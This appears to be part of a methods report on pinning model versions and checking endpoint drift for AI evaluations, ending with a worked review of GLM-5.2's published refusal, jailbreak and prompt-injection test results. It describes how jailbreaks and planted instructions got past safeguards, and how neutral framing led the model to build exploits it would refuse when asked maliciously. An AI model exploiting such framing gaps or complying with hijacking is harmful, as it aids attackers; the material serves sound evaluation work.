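| Use the developer's service | Normal access fees | Extra software may shape the results, and the developer sees the test questions |
| Use a checked provider | Often less than a dollar per test, plus the cost of a reference | A pass may miss an 8-bit build or partial substitution, and covers only the time of the check |
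| Require attestation | Slower service and a smaller choice of providers | It proves which files ran, not that they work correctly together |

Running the weights is the best choice if the model fits on the team's hardware and the team first reproduces a published score. The developer's service is a useful reference for capability, but Epoch notes that it often protects data less well than other providers, which matters if the test questions are private. The Mistral case shows that a developer's endpoint also needs to be checked.

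If a model is too large to run throughout the evaluation, a team can rent a machine to collect reference replies to the kind of prompts it will use. It can then choose a provider that declares its precision, compare token counts, confirm the output limit and reasoning setting, and test whether the endpoint's replies equal the stored ones. If the endpoint fails the test and the team cannot explain why, the results describe only that provider's service, as with any unmatched build.

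## Pinning exact identifiers for the evaluation window

Once a team has chosen a model and checked the copy it will use, it must keep that copy unchanged until it has collected the last result. Pinning a model means referring to it by an identifier that cannot later point to something else. Most everyday names are unsuitable because whoever controls the name can attach it to new files.

### Names that move and names that do not

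Hugging Face stores each model in a repository managed with Git, which keeps past versions of files. When the owner saves a change, Git records a "commit" and computes a hash from the files and their history, so a commit hash refers to only one version of the repository. A branch such as "main" is a label that moves to the newest commit.

| Identifier | Example | Can it later point to something else? |
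|---|---|---|
| Family name or alias | DeepSeek, gpt-4o, "latest" | Yes, whenever the owner decides |
| Branch | main | Yes, with every new commit |
| Tag | v1.0 | Only if the owner moves it |
| Dated name of a hosted model | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | It should not, but customers cannot check |
| Commit hash | 877b84a8f93f… (40 characters) | No |
| File digest | SHA-256 (64 characters) | No |

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, lists failing to pin a model version. It warns that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can all change without notice. Open weights let a team avoid this by running a known version itself. But *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that an open-weight model can still change or become inaccessible.

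### Fixing a revision on Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the Hub's download functions fetch the latest version of the main branch by default. To get a particular version, the user sets the `revision` parameter to a branch, a tag or a commit hash. A commit hash must be full-length, not the seven-character form that many web pages and papers show.

If a script downloads the model into a local folder every time it starts and doesn't name a revision, it will replace any files that have changed since the last run. A team could start an evaluation on Monday with one chat template and resume on Thursday with another. A team that forgot to pin the revision can often recover the revision's hash, because the library's normal cache includes it in the folder path.

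Developers change models' repositories after release. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (2025) sorts these changes by topic, including configuration files, the maximum input length, weight files, the licence and the named base model. A corrected licence field does not affect a model's replies, but a new template can, as the repairs to Kimi K2's template showed. If one team had tested Kimi K2 with the old template and another with the repaired one, they would have reported very different behaviour.

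*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) lists the repository, precision, commit and download date for each of 15 models, which is more than most papers provide. However, the commit hashes have only seven characters, so anyone repeating the work must first look up the full ones.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) gives 12 characters of each hash and supplies the rest in its accompanying materials. Its list also shows that the model the paper calls "Llama 3.1 8B" is a third party's "abliterated" copy, altered to refuse less, which is not clear from the short name. For a 4-bit model, the researchers had the file's digest but could not confirm that the file came from the same revision as the 16-bit model, so they could not attribute differences between the two to quantization alone.

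### What the manifest contains

A commit hash covers everything in the repository, usually including the tokenizer, chat template and configuration, but not the engine, the hardware or a run's settings. The team records all of these in a manifest, a short file stored with the results. This example is for a team that runs Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on its own machines.

| Field | Example entry | What it prevents |
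|---|---|---|
| Repository and commit | Qwen/Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 5ede1c97bbab… (write out the full hash) | A later commit replaces the files |
| File digests | SHA-256 of every weight, tokenizer and configuration file | A damaged or altered copy passes for the original |
| Build and its source | BF16 (16-bit), as published; for a quantized copy, also the tool and source commit | A change of checkpoint looks like an effect of quantization |
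| Chat template | Saved text, with any date in it fixed | Wrong markers, or a prompt that changes every day |
| Engine | vLLM, with exact version, launch options and cache precision | An upgrade changes a default halfway through |
| Hardware | Two H100 GPUs | Another processor rounds differently |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, at most 4,096 tokens per reply | The engine applies its own defaults |
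| System prompt | Full text, or "none" | A default prompt makes the model stricter or looser |
| Reasoning setting | None available; otherwise "off" or the effort level | The model reasons in some runs and not in others |
| Window | 1–28 March | Results from different periods get mixed |

The hardware entry is there because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, GPU count and GPU version can all change a model's replies significantly. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought and answer.

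The judge and the scoring script belong in the manifest too, because the provider of a hosted judge can change it.

### Fixing a hosted endpoint

A team that uses a hosted model can't pin its files, but it can send every request to the same service. The table shows four options that restrict OpenRouter's default routing, with values for DeepInfra's 8-bit Gemma 4 31B endpoint.

| Option | Default | Setting for an evaluation | Effect |
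|---|---|---|---|
| order | Not set | deepinfra/fp8 | Names one endpoint |
| allow_fallbacks | true | false | The request fails instead of going to another provider |
| require_parameters | false | true | Excludes endpoints that do not support every setting |
| quantizations | Not set | fp8 | Excludes endpoints that declare another precision |

The name in the first row has to be complete, because "deepinfra" alone would also match the provider's turbo endpoint. Some providers serve the same build from several regions, in which case the name should also include the region. The team should avoid adding ":nitro" or ":floor" to the model's name, because these suffixes direct the router to the fastest or cheapest service and make additional endpoints eligible.

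With fallbacks off, some requests will fail when the endpoint is busy. The team can retry those later, whereas it may not notice a reply from another provider among the results.

These options fix the route but not what the provider runs. The label "fp8" is the provider's own description. The provider can load other weights, upgrade the engine or add a system prompt without changing the endpoint name, so the name, like a Git branch, doesn't pin a version the way a commit hash does.

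### How often hosted models change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the probabilities it returned for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers compared the averages of 24 consecutive samples with those of the next 24. They counted a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level.

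The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Fireworks had 9 across 14 endpoints, while Hyperbolic had none across 8. When they asked some of the providers about earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given change was new weights, a different precision or an engine upgrade. One case at Chutes was probably a superficial tokenizer change, since the decoded tokens changed but the probabilities did not.

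Across a combined 42.8 years of observation, endpoints changed at a rate of 0.86 times per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has a 9% chance of changing during a six-week window. If changes are independent, a team that uses ten endpoints has a 63% chance of seeing at least one change. The true risk depends heavily on the provider, and the method's high threshold probably misses smaller changes.

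Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, instead asked each model obscure questions with numerical answers, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and kept the questions it answered consistently, whether or not the answers were correct. They repeated these questions later and counted how often the endpoint's answers differed from the stored ones. They named a provider for each model and turned fallbacks off, so the router could not cause a difference by switching providers.

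They tested 16 models five times over 64 days, from 15 March to 18 May 2026. All 16 were still consistent in week 7. By week 9, the share of changed answers for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, or from about 4 of its 243 questions to about 19 (p = 0.023). One such result among 16 models could be chance, but the researchers reproduced the shift on the model's official API, which makes chance less likely and suggests that the router was not responsible. Llama 4 Scout also failed narrowly in week 9 (p = 0.046), but its answers had been unsteady from the start.

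On 10 September, Fang and colleagues retested 11 of the endpoints once each, and 10 gave answers consistent with their original ones. The exception was GLM-5, whose share of changed answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. The chance of a rise that large without a real change is less than one in a billion.

A pass in this test is only weak evidence that an endpoint is unchanged. In a separate trial, none of nine quantized endpoints failed when compared with full-precision references. A provider could therefore switch from 8-bit to 4-bit quantization without failing the test, and such a change may alter refusals.

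### Why identical requests get different replies

The same request can get two different replies even if the model hasn't changed. Sampling is one cause, but replies can differ even at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240.

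Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation at hosted endpoints to batching, where the server processes many users' requests together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is and can affect the order in which the engine adds numbers, so other people's requests can change the rounding in the calculations that produce an evaluator's reply. As with quantization, this matters mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely.

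The lab sent Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed. When the lab replaced the engine's routines with ones that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

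Teams that run their own models can use such routines, though the routines slow the engine down. In the lab's test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another engine. *GYROval* (2026) reports that hosted endpoints do not guarantee identical replies as of September 2026.

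Refusals vary from run to run as well. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts got inconsistent labels across the five runs at temperature zero, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. Some of this variation came from the labelling model, which alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts with inconsistent labels for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero.

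Over a few hundred prompts, changes from refusal to compliance largely cancel out changes from compliance to refusal, so a check for drift should compare refusal rates instead of single answers.

### A drift check

In a drift check, the team sends the endpoint a set of harmful requests at the start of the window, repeats this later and compares the two refusal rates. The number of prompts depends on the size of the change that the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each run needs about

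n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 prompts in each run. For a fall from 90% to 85%, each run needs about 680.

If the endpoint refuses 180 of 200 requests on the first day (90%) and 162 of 200 a week later (81%), a two-proportion test gives z = 2.6. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1% of the time. If the endpoint had refused 172 the second time (86%), z would be 1.2 and the team would have no good reason to suspect a change.

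The formula treats the two runs as separate samples, which is right if the team draws new prompts from a larger pool for each run. If the team reuses the same prompts, it can count how many labels change in each direction, as in the paired comparison of two builds. About 120 prompts are then enough to detect a 10-point fall if 15% of the labels change.

The check should use the same settings as the evaluation. The team should also save every reply and use one version of the judge to label both runs together, so that a change in the judge does not look like a change in the model. Adding harmless requests and a few dozen capability tasks helps catch changes that don't affect the refusal rate.

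A sensible schedule is one run before the first evaluation, one a week during the window and one after the last. The team should run an extra check if the provider announces a change, or if errors or billed token counts suddenly look different. Chauvin and colleagues raise the possibility that some providers switch to lighter models when traffic is heavy, so spreading each run over a day is better than sending everything in ten minutes.

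More frequent checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm, which is up to 19% for four comparisons at the 5% level. The team should repeat a failed check with another 200 prompts before acting on it.

Between these runs, a team can watch for changes with the one-letter method, which would cost about $0.14 a year for hourly requests at GPT-4.1's prices. The method only works on endpoints that report token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter did so. The method also can't show whether a change affects refusals, so an alarm should lead to a full drift check.

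A team running the model on its own machines can recompute the file digests at the start and end of the window. It needs a drift check only if the engine, driver or hardware changes. If it uses deterministic routines and the same hardware and software, it can also rerun a few saved prompts and expect identical text.

### Objections to pinning

Templates and engines are most likely to contain faults in the first weeks after a model's release, as Epoch AI's results for GLM-4.6 suggest, and pinning preserves those faults. A team that pins on release day may spend a month measuring a bug that others have already fixed. Reproducing a published score before the window opens will catch the worst cases. The team should review the model again when the window closes and adopt any fixes before the next window opens.

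Results also go out of date as new models are released. When Fang and colleagues expanded their test in September 2026, they added 13 models released since March. A team can update its models between evaluation windows and connect the windows with an overlap run, which tests the old and new versions on the same tasks at the same time. If it replaced models halfway through a window, it would lose the comparison it set out to make.

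For example, the old version scores 71% in March. In June, it scores 70% on the same questions and the new version scores 76%. The old version's score barely changed, so the test probably stayed the same, and the team can attribute the six-point gap in June to the new version. Without rerunning the old version, the team could not have separated the new model's improvement from a change in its own scripts.

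Finally, hosts withdraw models, and a hash is no help if nobody still offers the files. Where the licence permits, the team should keep its own copy, even of a model it can't run. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 560 GB, which fits on a single disk. If the endpoint disappears, the team can load these files on a rented machine. The results may differ from the old endpoint's, since the provider may have used another build or engine, but later researchers will have a fixed model to test.

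### When something changes during the window

The French site *compar:IA* shows how unplanned changes can make results hard to compare. Besides the differences in system prompts and precision mentioned earlier, the site switched from running its models on credits from Scaleway, OVH, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face to using services that charge by the token, including OpenRouter. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, enough to keep random error small in many comparisons, but more votes can't correct for a model that ran under different conditions in different months. A public service that operates all year can hardly freeze its models, but it can attach a manifest number to every vote so that analysts can separate the periods.

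An evaluation team has more control, and should decide before it sees any scores how to handle changes. Otherwise it may be tempted to rerun only the models that did badly.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer adds a commit to the repository | Keep the pinned copy and consider the new version at the next review |
| The engine needs a security fix | Install it, run a drift check and record both versions |
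| The team finds a bug that damages replies | Fix it, rerun every affected model from the start and keep the old results under the old manifest |
| A drift check fails twice, or the provider announces a change | Stop testing that model and treat all results since the last passed check as doubtful |
| The provider withdraws the model | Move to the stored copy or another endpoint and start that model again |
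| The judge or scoring script changes | Rescore all saved replies with one version |

If checks run weekly and the service passes on day 14 but fails twice on day 21, the results from days 15 to 21 are in doubt. If the team can't restore the old service to finish the remaining tasks, the results up to day 14 may also be unusable for the planned comparison, and the team has to rerun all the model's tasks on a copy it can hold fixed. If there is no time for that, it can report the two periods as separate services, each with its dates and manifest, but it should not average their results into one score.

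## A review worked through: GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Newer open-weight models exist, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI assessed in July, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August. This section uses GLM-5.2 as its example because CAISI (2026) published a full independent assessment of it, and few open-weight models have one. CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July.

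Suppose a team with one server of eight H200 GPUs is considering GLM-5.2 for a comparison of capabilities across several open-weight models and for a separate study of refusals.

### Origin and licence

In its code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai calls GLM-5.1 the predecessor of GLM-5.2. The Decoder also describes GLM-5.2 as building on GLM-5.1 in its press report on the release, *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. Z.ai's repository lists all three models at 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active per token.

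Z.ai may have made GLM-5.2 by training GLM-5.1 further or by going back to an earlier GLM-5 checkpoint, so GLM-5.1 is not necessarily its parent. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, which collects Z.ai's technical statements, reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 with a new attention component from "mid-training" onwards, a stage before the final fine-tuning. This suggests that Z.ai started from an earlier checkpoint, but doesn't confirm it. The weights of all three models are public, so the team could compare them if the answer mattered.

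It matters little for these two uses, as long as the team counts the GLM-5 models as one family. GLM-5.3 is also in that family, because Z.ai says it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training.

The reviewer will also notice that Hugging Face gives the size as 753 billion parameters, not 744 billion. This could be a sign of two different checkpoints, but there is a simpler explanation. The model has an extra layer that drafts tokens ahead to speed up replies. From the dimensions that SemiAnalysis lists, and assuming the usual three matrices per expert, the experts in that layer hold

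256 experts × 3 matrices × 6,144 × 2,048 ≈ 9.7 billion parameters,

which is almost exactly the difference. Z.ai's headline figure probably leaves the layer out.

The licence is simpler. The *GLM-5.2* repository on Hugging Face contains the MIT licence with a 2026 copyright notice from Zhipu AI, so the team may run refusal and jailbreak tests and publish a quantized copy. If Z.ai made every model in the chain, no older licence adds conditions, but the team again has only Z.ai's word that it did. A host can add its own terms. On its *GLM-5.2* page, NVIDIA applies its trial terms and its Open Model Agreement to the hosted copy, and mentions the MIT licence as additional information. A team that later moves to the successor, *GLM-5.3* (2026), will have to read a new licence, because the model's metadata list its licence as "other".

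### What GLM-5.2 refused

Z.ai published no safeguards results for the model, so the main evidence is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers three kinds of request.

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 single questions, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most |
| The same requests with a jailbreak | The most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model | Refused most, and often gave less detail than without the jailbreak |
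| Agentic exploit development | 10 ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 turns each | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of unstated size, with and without a jailbreak | Answered more often than the American models, and less often than other Chinese models |

Language models graded the replies to the cyber and biology questions, and CAISI counted only "fully compliant" replies as compliance. It also measured how detailed each reply was by the share of relevant keywords it contained. A reply can contain the right keywords and still be wrong, and CAISI says its biology test does not assess accuracy.

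The jailbreak result is a little stronger than it looks. Picking the best of 30 attacks for each model tends to raise the compliance rate, since the attacker gets 30 tries, yet GLM-5.2's rate stayed low. But all 30 jailbreaks were public, so Z.ai could have trained against them. The margin of error is also wide, because there were only 30 requests.

The American models' biology results include the effect of their filters, as they do in Artificial Analysis' ranking. CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from training.

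None of these tests measures over-refusal, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence on it. GLM-5.2 refused 2.2% of 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the rate for harmless ones is probably lower. However, a model that rarely refuses ordinary prompts can still refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

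CAISI also tested whether planted instructions could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent with emails, calendars and documents. None of 31 public attacks ever succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. But in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another open model, GLM-5.2's behaviour reached at least level 2 on the report's severity scale in 45% of cases across 40 tasks with planted instructions. The two evaluations used different attacks and scoring, so CAISI's results are not enough to assume that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking in general.

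### Why refusing one request did not predict the other

GLM-5.2 declined most of the malicious cyber questions but worked on every exploit task. CAISI suggests that the framing explains the difference. Because many cyber tasks have both good and bad uses, CAISI gave each of the 30 questions an openly malicious purpose. ExploitBench tasks have no such purpose. The model receives a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. A defender might do the same to find out how urgent the patch is.

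A model that has learned to recognise bad intentions from the wording will refuse the question but accept the task, even if the task produces something far more useful to an attacker.

The format could also be responsible. The questions needed one reply, whereas the exploit tasks took up to 300 turns, and most individual steps, such as compiling a program or reading a crash log, look innocent. But the figures in *K2-Horizon* suggest that format isn't the whole explanation. GLM-5.2 also worked as an agent there and fully refused 71.6% of 194 openly malicious requests, so it can still refuse as an agent when the purpose is plain. Those tasks differed from CAISI's, so this supports the framing explanation without proving it.

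GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, shows the same gap. *CyberDualEval* (2026) divides security work into phases, from analysing a flaw to exploiting it. GLM-5.3 refused none of the later phases, where the model must demonstrate or exploit the flaw, while five of the seven closed models refused all of them.

Jailbreak results, however, do not carry over from one model to the other, because later training can change refusals a great deal even when the base model is shared. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, and their attacks differ from CAISI's.

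GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks, but its true refusal rate on such tasks could be as high as 28%, by the interval used in earlier sections. That rate is very unlikely to match its refusal rate on the malicious questions.

### The build that CAISI ran

Z.ai publishes the weights at 16 bits and in FP8. CAISI downloaded the weights and served the FP8 version because it "seems to be the version that Z.ai itself serves for users". CAISI bases this on an OpenRouter listing of 8-bit endpoints for the model, but providers supply these labels themselves, so the listing is not proof.

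The FP8 files, at about 755 GB, also fit in the 1,128 GB of memory on eight H200 GPUs. At 16 bits, the model's 753 billion parameters would take up about 1,500 GB, which is too much. vLLM's *GLM 5.2*, a guide to running the model, calls FP8 the practical default for this reason.

To check its setup and the effect of quantization, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. On GPQA Diamond it scored 91.4 ± 2.0, and the developer's figure in *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the card for the 8-bit build, is 91.2. With 198 questions, the standard error of a 91.4% score is

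√(0.914 × 0.086 / 198) = 0.020, or 2.0 points,

so the ± is one standard error and the 95% interval runs from about 87.5 to 95.3. The two scores agree closely, which makes a serious fault in the setup unlikely. A real loss of two or three points could still have gone unnoticed. The other check was AIME 2026, a mathematics competition on which Z.ai reports 99.2. CAISI says that it reproduced this result but does not print its own score. The 98.6 in its results table is for OTIS AIME 2025, a mock exam with different problems.

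Both checks measure capability, using science questions and competition mathematics that give a model almost nothing to refuse, so the results would be the same even if quantization had weakened its refusals. CAISI reports no safeguards results for the 16-bit build, so its assessment doesn't show whether the two builds refuse alike. A team can avoid this problem by running Z.ai's FP8 files, the build on which CAISI measured refusals. If it prefers the 16-bit files, it would need to run a paired test first.

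The label "FP8" does not identify a specific set of files, because more than one build uses it. ginsongsong's *GLM-5.2-FP8-PTPC* rounds Z.ai's 8-bit weights again, in a different pattern, to suit AMD processors.

Smaller copies need more caution. PhalaCloud's *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* (2026) stores most of the weights at 4 bits, which cuts those weights to 368 GB and leaves room for the full million-token context on the team's server. It scores 90.9 on GPQA Diamond, and PhalaCloud reports "no measurable quality loss". On a test of long documents it scores 76.0 against a reference of 69.7, so the two scores probably come from different test conditions. PhalaCloud reports no refusal test, and the quantization method it used, AWQ, sometimes kept quality but lost refusals in Kadadekar's audit.

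Hugging Face's *GLM-5.2* collection shows that Z.ai changed both repositories on 2 July, sixteen days after the release and six days before CAISI finished. CAISI gives no commit hash, so it may have used the files from before or after the change. The team can check the repository's history to see which files changed. If only the model card changed, the weights are the same either way. A card may have been edited, because SemiAnalysis found a score of 16.7 on the physics test CritPt in Z.ai's model card, whereas a copy of the FP8 card gives 20.9.

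### Settings that change the results

Z.ai recommends a system prompt for mathematics that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests were 5–10% lower. On each of the three mathematics tests, the best and worst of the five models were less than four points apart, so leaving out this short prompt could move GLM-5.2 from level with the others to clearly last. CAISI does not explain the drop, but the most likely reason is that the prompt helps the grader find the final answer.

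Reasoning effort matters even more. According to OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page for the model, Artificial Analysis measured 89.5% on GPQA Diamond at maximum effort and 68.6% with reasoning turned off. The chat template selects maximum effort unless the request contains the exact word "high", so a team that asks for "low" or "medium" gets the maximum. Users in a Hugging Face discussion, *GLM-5.2*, proposed editing the template to make "high" the default. A provider that followed this advice would run the model at a lower effort under the same name.

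CAISI ran the GLM-5.2 weights on its own cloud servers, with maximum reasoning and the settings that Z.ai recommends. It warns that a hosted API may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. OpenRouter lists 24 providers for the model. One host's page, Featherless' *GLM-5.2* (2026), uses the name of the 16-bit repository, but the host serves an FP8 build with a context of 32,000 tokens. Z.ai allowed up to 163,840 tokens for a single reply in its reasoning tests, so long answers would be cut short on Featherless.

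### The review record

The record below is for a team that will run Z.ai's FP8 build on its own server. "To be filled" marks what the team still has to find or decide.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, released 16 June 2026 | Confirmed |
| Repository | zai-org/GLM-5.2-FP8 | Confirmed |
| Commit hash | To be filled | Check what changed on 2 July |
| File digests | To be filled | Compute after download |
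| Lineage | GLM-5 family; predecessor GLM-5.1 | Z.ai's statement; starting checkpoint unknown |
| Licence | MIT, copyright 2026 Zhipu AI | Save the text with the pinned files |
| Capability | GPQA Diamond: 91.4 ± 2.0 (CAISI), 91.2 (Z.ai) | Independent check on FP8 |
| Refusals, malicious cyber questions | Most of 30, with and without jailbreaks | Exact rates to be filled from CAISI's charts |
| Refusals, exploit tasks | 0 of 10 | Small sample |
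| Refusals, biology | Fewer than American models | Number of questions unknown |
| Over-refusal | 2.2% of 100,000 ordinary prompts | Build to be confirmed; no test with harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
| Quantization match | Same format as CAISI's build | Same revision not confirmed |
| Chat template | To be filled with the saved text | Effort defaults to maximum |
| Engine | To be filled; vLLM 0.23.0 is one candidate | CAISI does not name its engine |
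| Cache precision | To be filled | vLLM's guide uses FP8 for the longest contexts |
| Hardware | Eight H200 GPUs | CAISI used H200, B200 and B300 |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, at most 163,840 tokens | Z.ai's settings for reasoning tests |
| System prompt | Z.ai's format prompt for mathematics; otherwise to be filled | Use the same text in every run |
| Evaluation window | To be filled | |

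The full commit hash in this record has to come from the GLM-5.2-FP8 repository. A full hash for GLM-5.3 is easy to find, and a reviewer could easily copy it here by mistake because the two repositories have nearly the same name.

vLLM advises anyone who wants tool calls and faster drafting together to use the latest main branch of its code. The team would then have to pin a commit in the engine entry too, or do without the faster drafting.

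### Decisions for the two uses

The reviewer makes one of three decisions for each use. "Accept" means the published evidence covers the build and settings the team will use, so the team only has to complete the record. "Accept with conditions" means the evidence has a gap the team can close before the window opens. "Reject" means the team cannot close the gap in time, or the terms forbid the use.

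The team accepts GLM-5.2 for the capability comparison because the licence permits this use, an independent tester has run the same kind of build, and the team can check its own setup against a known score. Before the first run, the team should fill in the missing identifiers. It should run the model at maximum effort throughout and count refusals separately from wrong answers, especially in biology.

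The team should still compare GLM-5.2 with other models using scores it has measured itself, not a mix of published scores. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 41.7 ± 4.5 for GLM-5.2 and 60.7 ± 4.0 for Opus 4.8, and it judged GLM-5.2's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 21.4 ± 0.9 for GLM-5.2 using its own version of the test. SemiAnalysis says Z.ai later reported 24.4.

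The decision for the refusal study is to accept GLM-5.2 with conditions. CAISI's questions are private, so the team can't rerun them to check its own setup, and there are too few of them to serve as a baseline. The team therefore has to measure its own baseline on the pinned FP8 files, using several hundred requests and a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The team also has to report refusal rates for openly malicious and neutrally worded requests separately. If GLM-5.2 refused 27 of 30 malicious questions and none of 10 neutrally worded exploit tasks, the combined rate of 67.5% wouldn't describe its behaviour on either kind. The team can draw conclusions only about the released weights, because CAISI didn't test a version with the refusals removed.

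Either of two changes to the plan would turn this into a rejection. If the team used PhalaCloud's 4-bit copy and had no time for a paired test, it could not tell whether its results reflected Z.ai's training or the effects of rounding. It would face a similar doubt if it let OpenRouter choose among the 24 providers.
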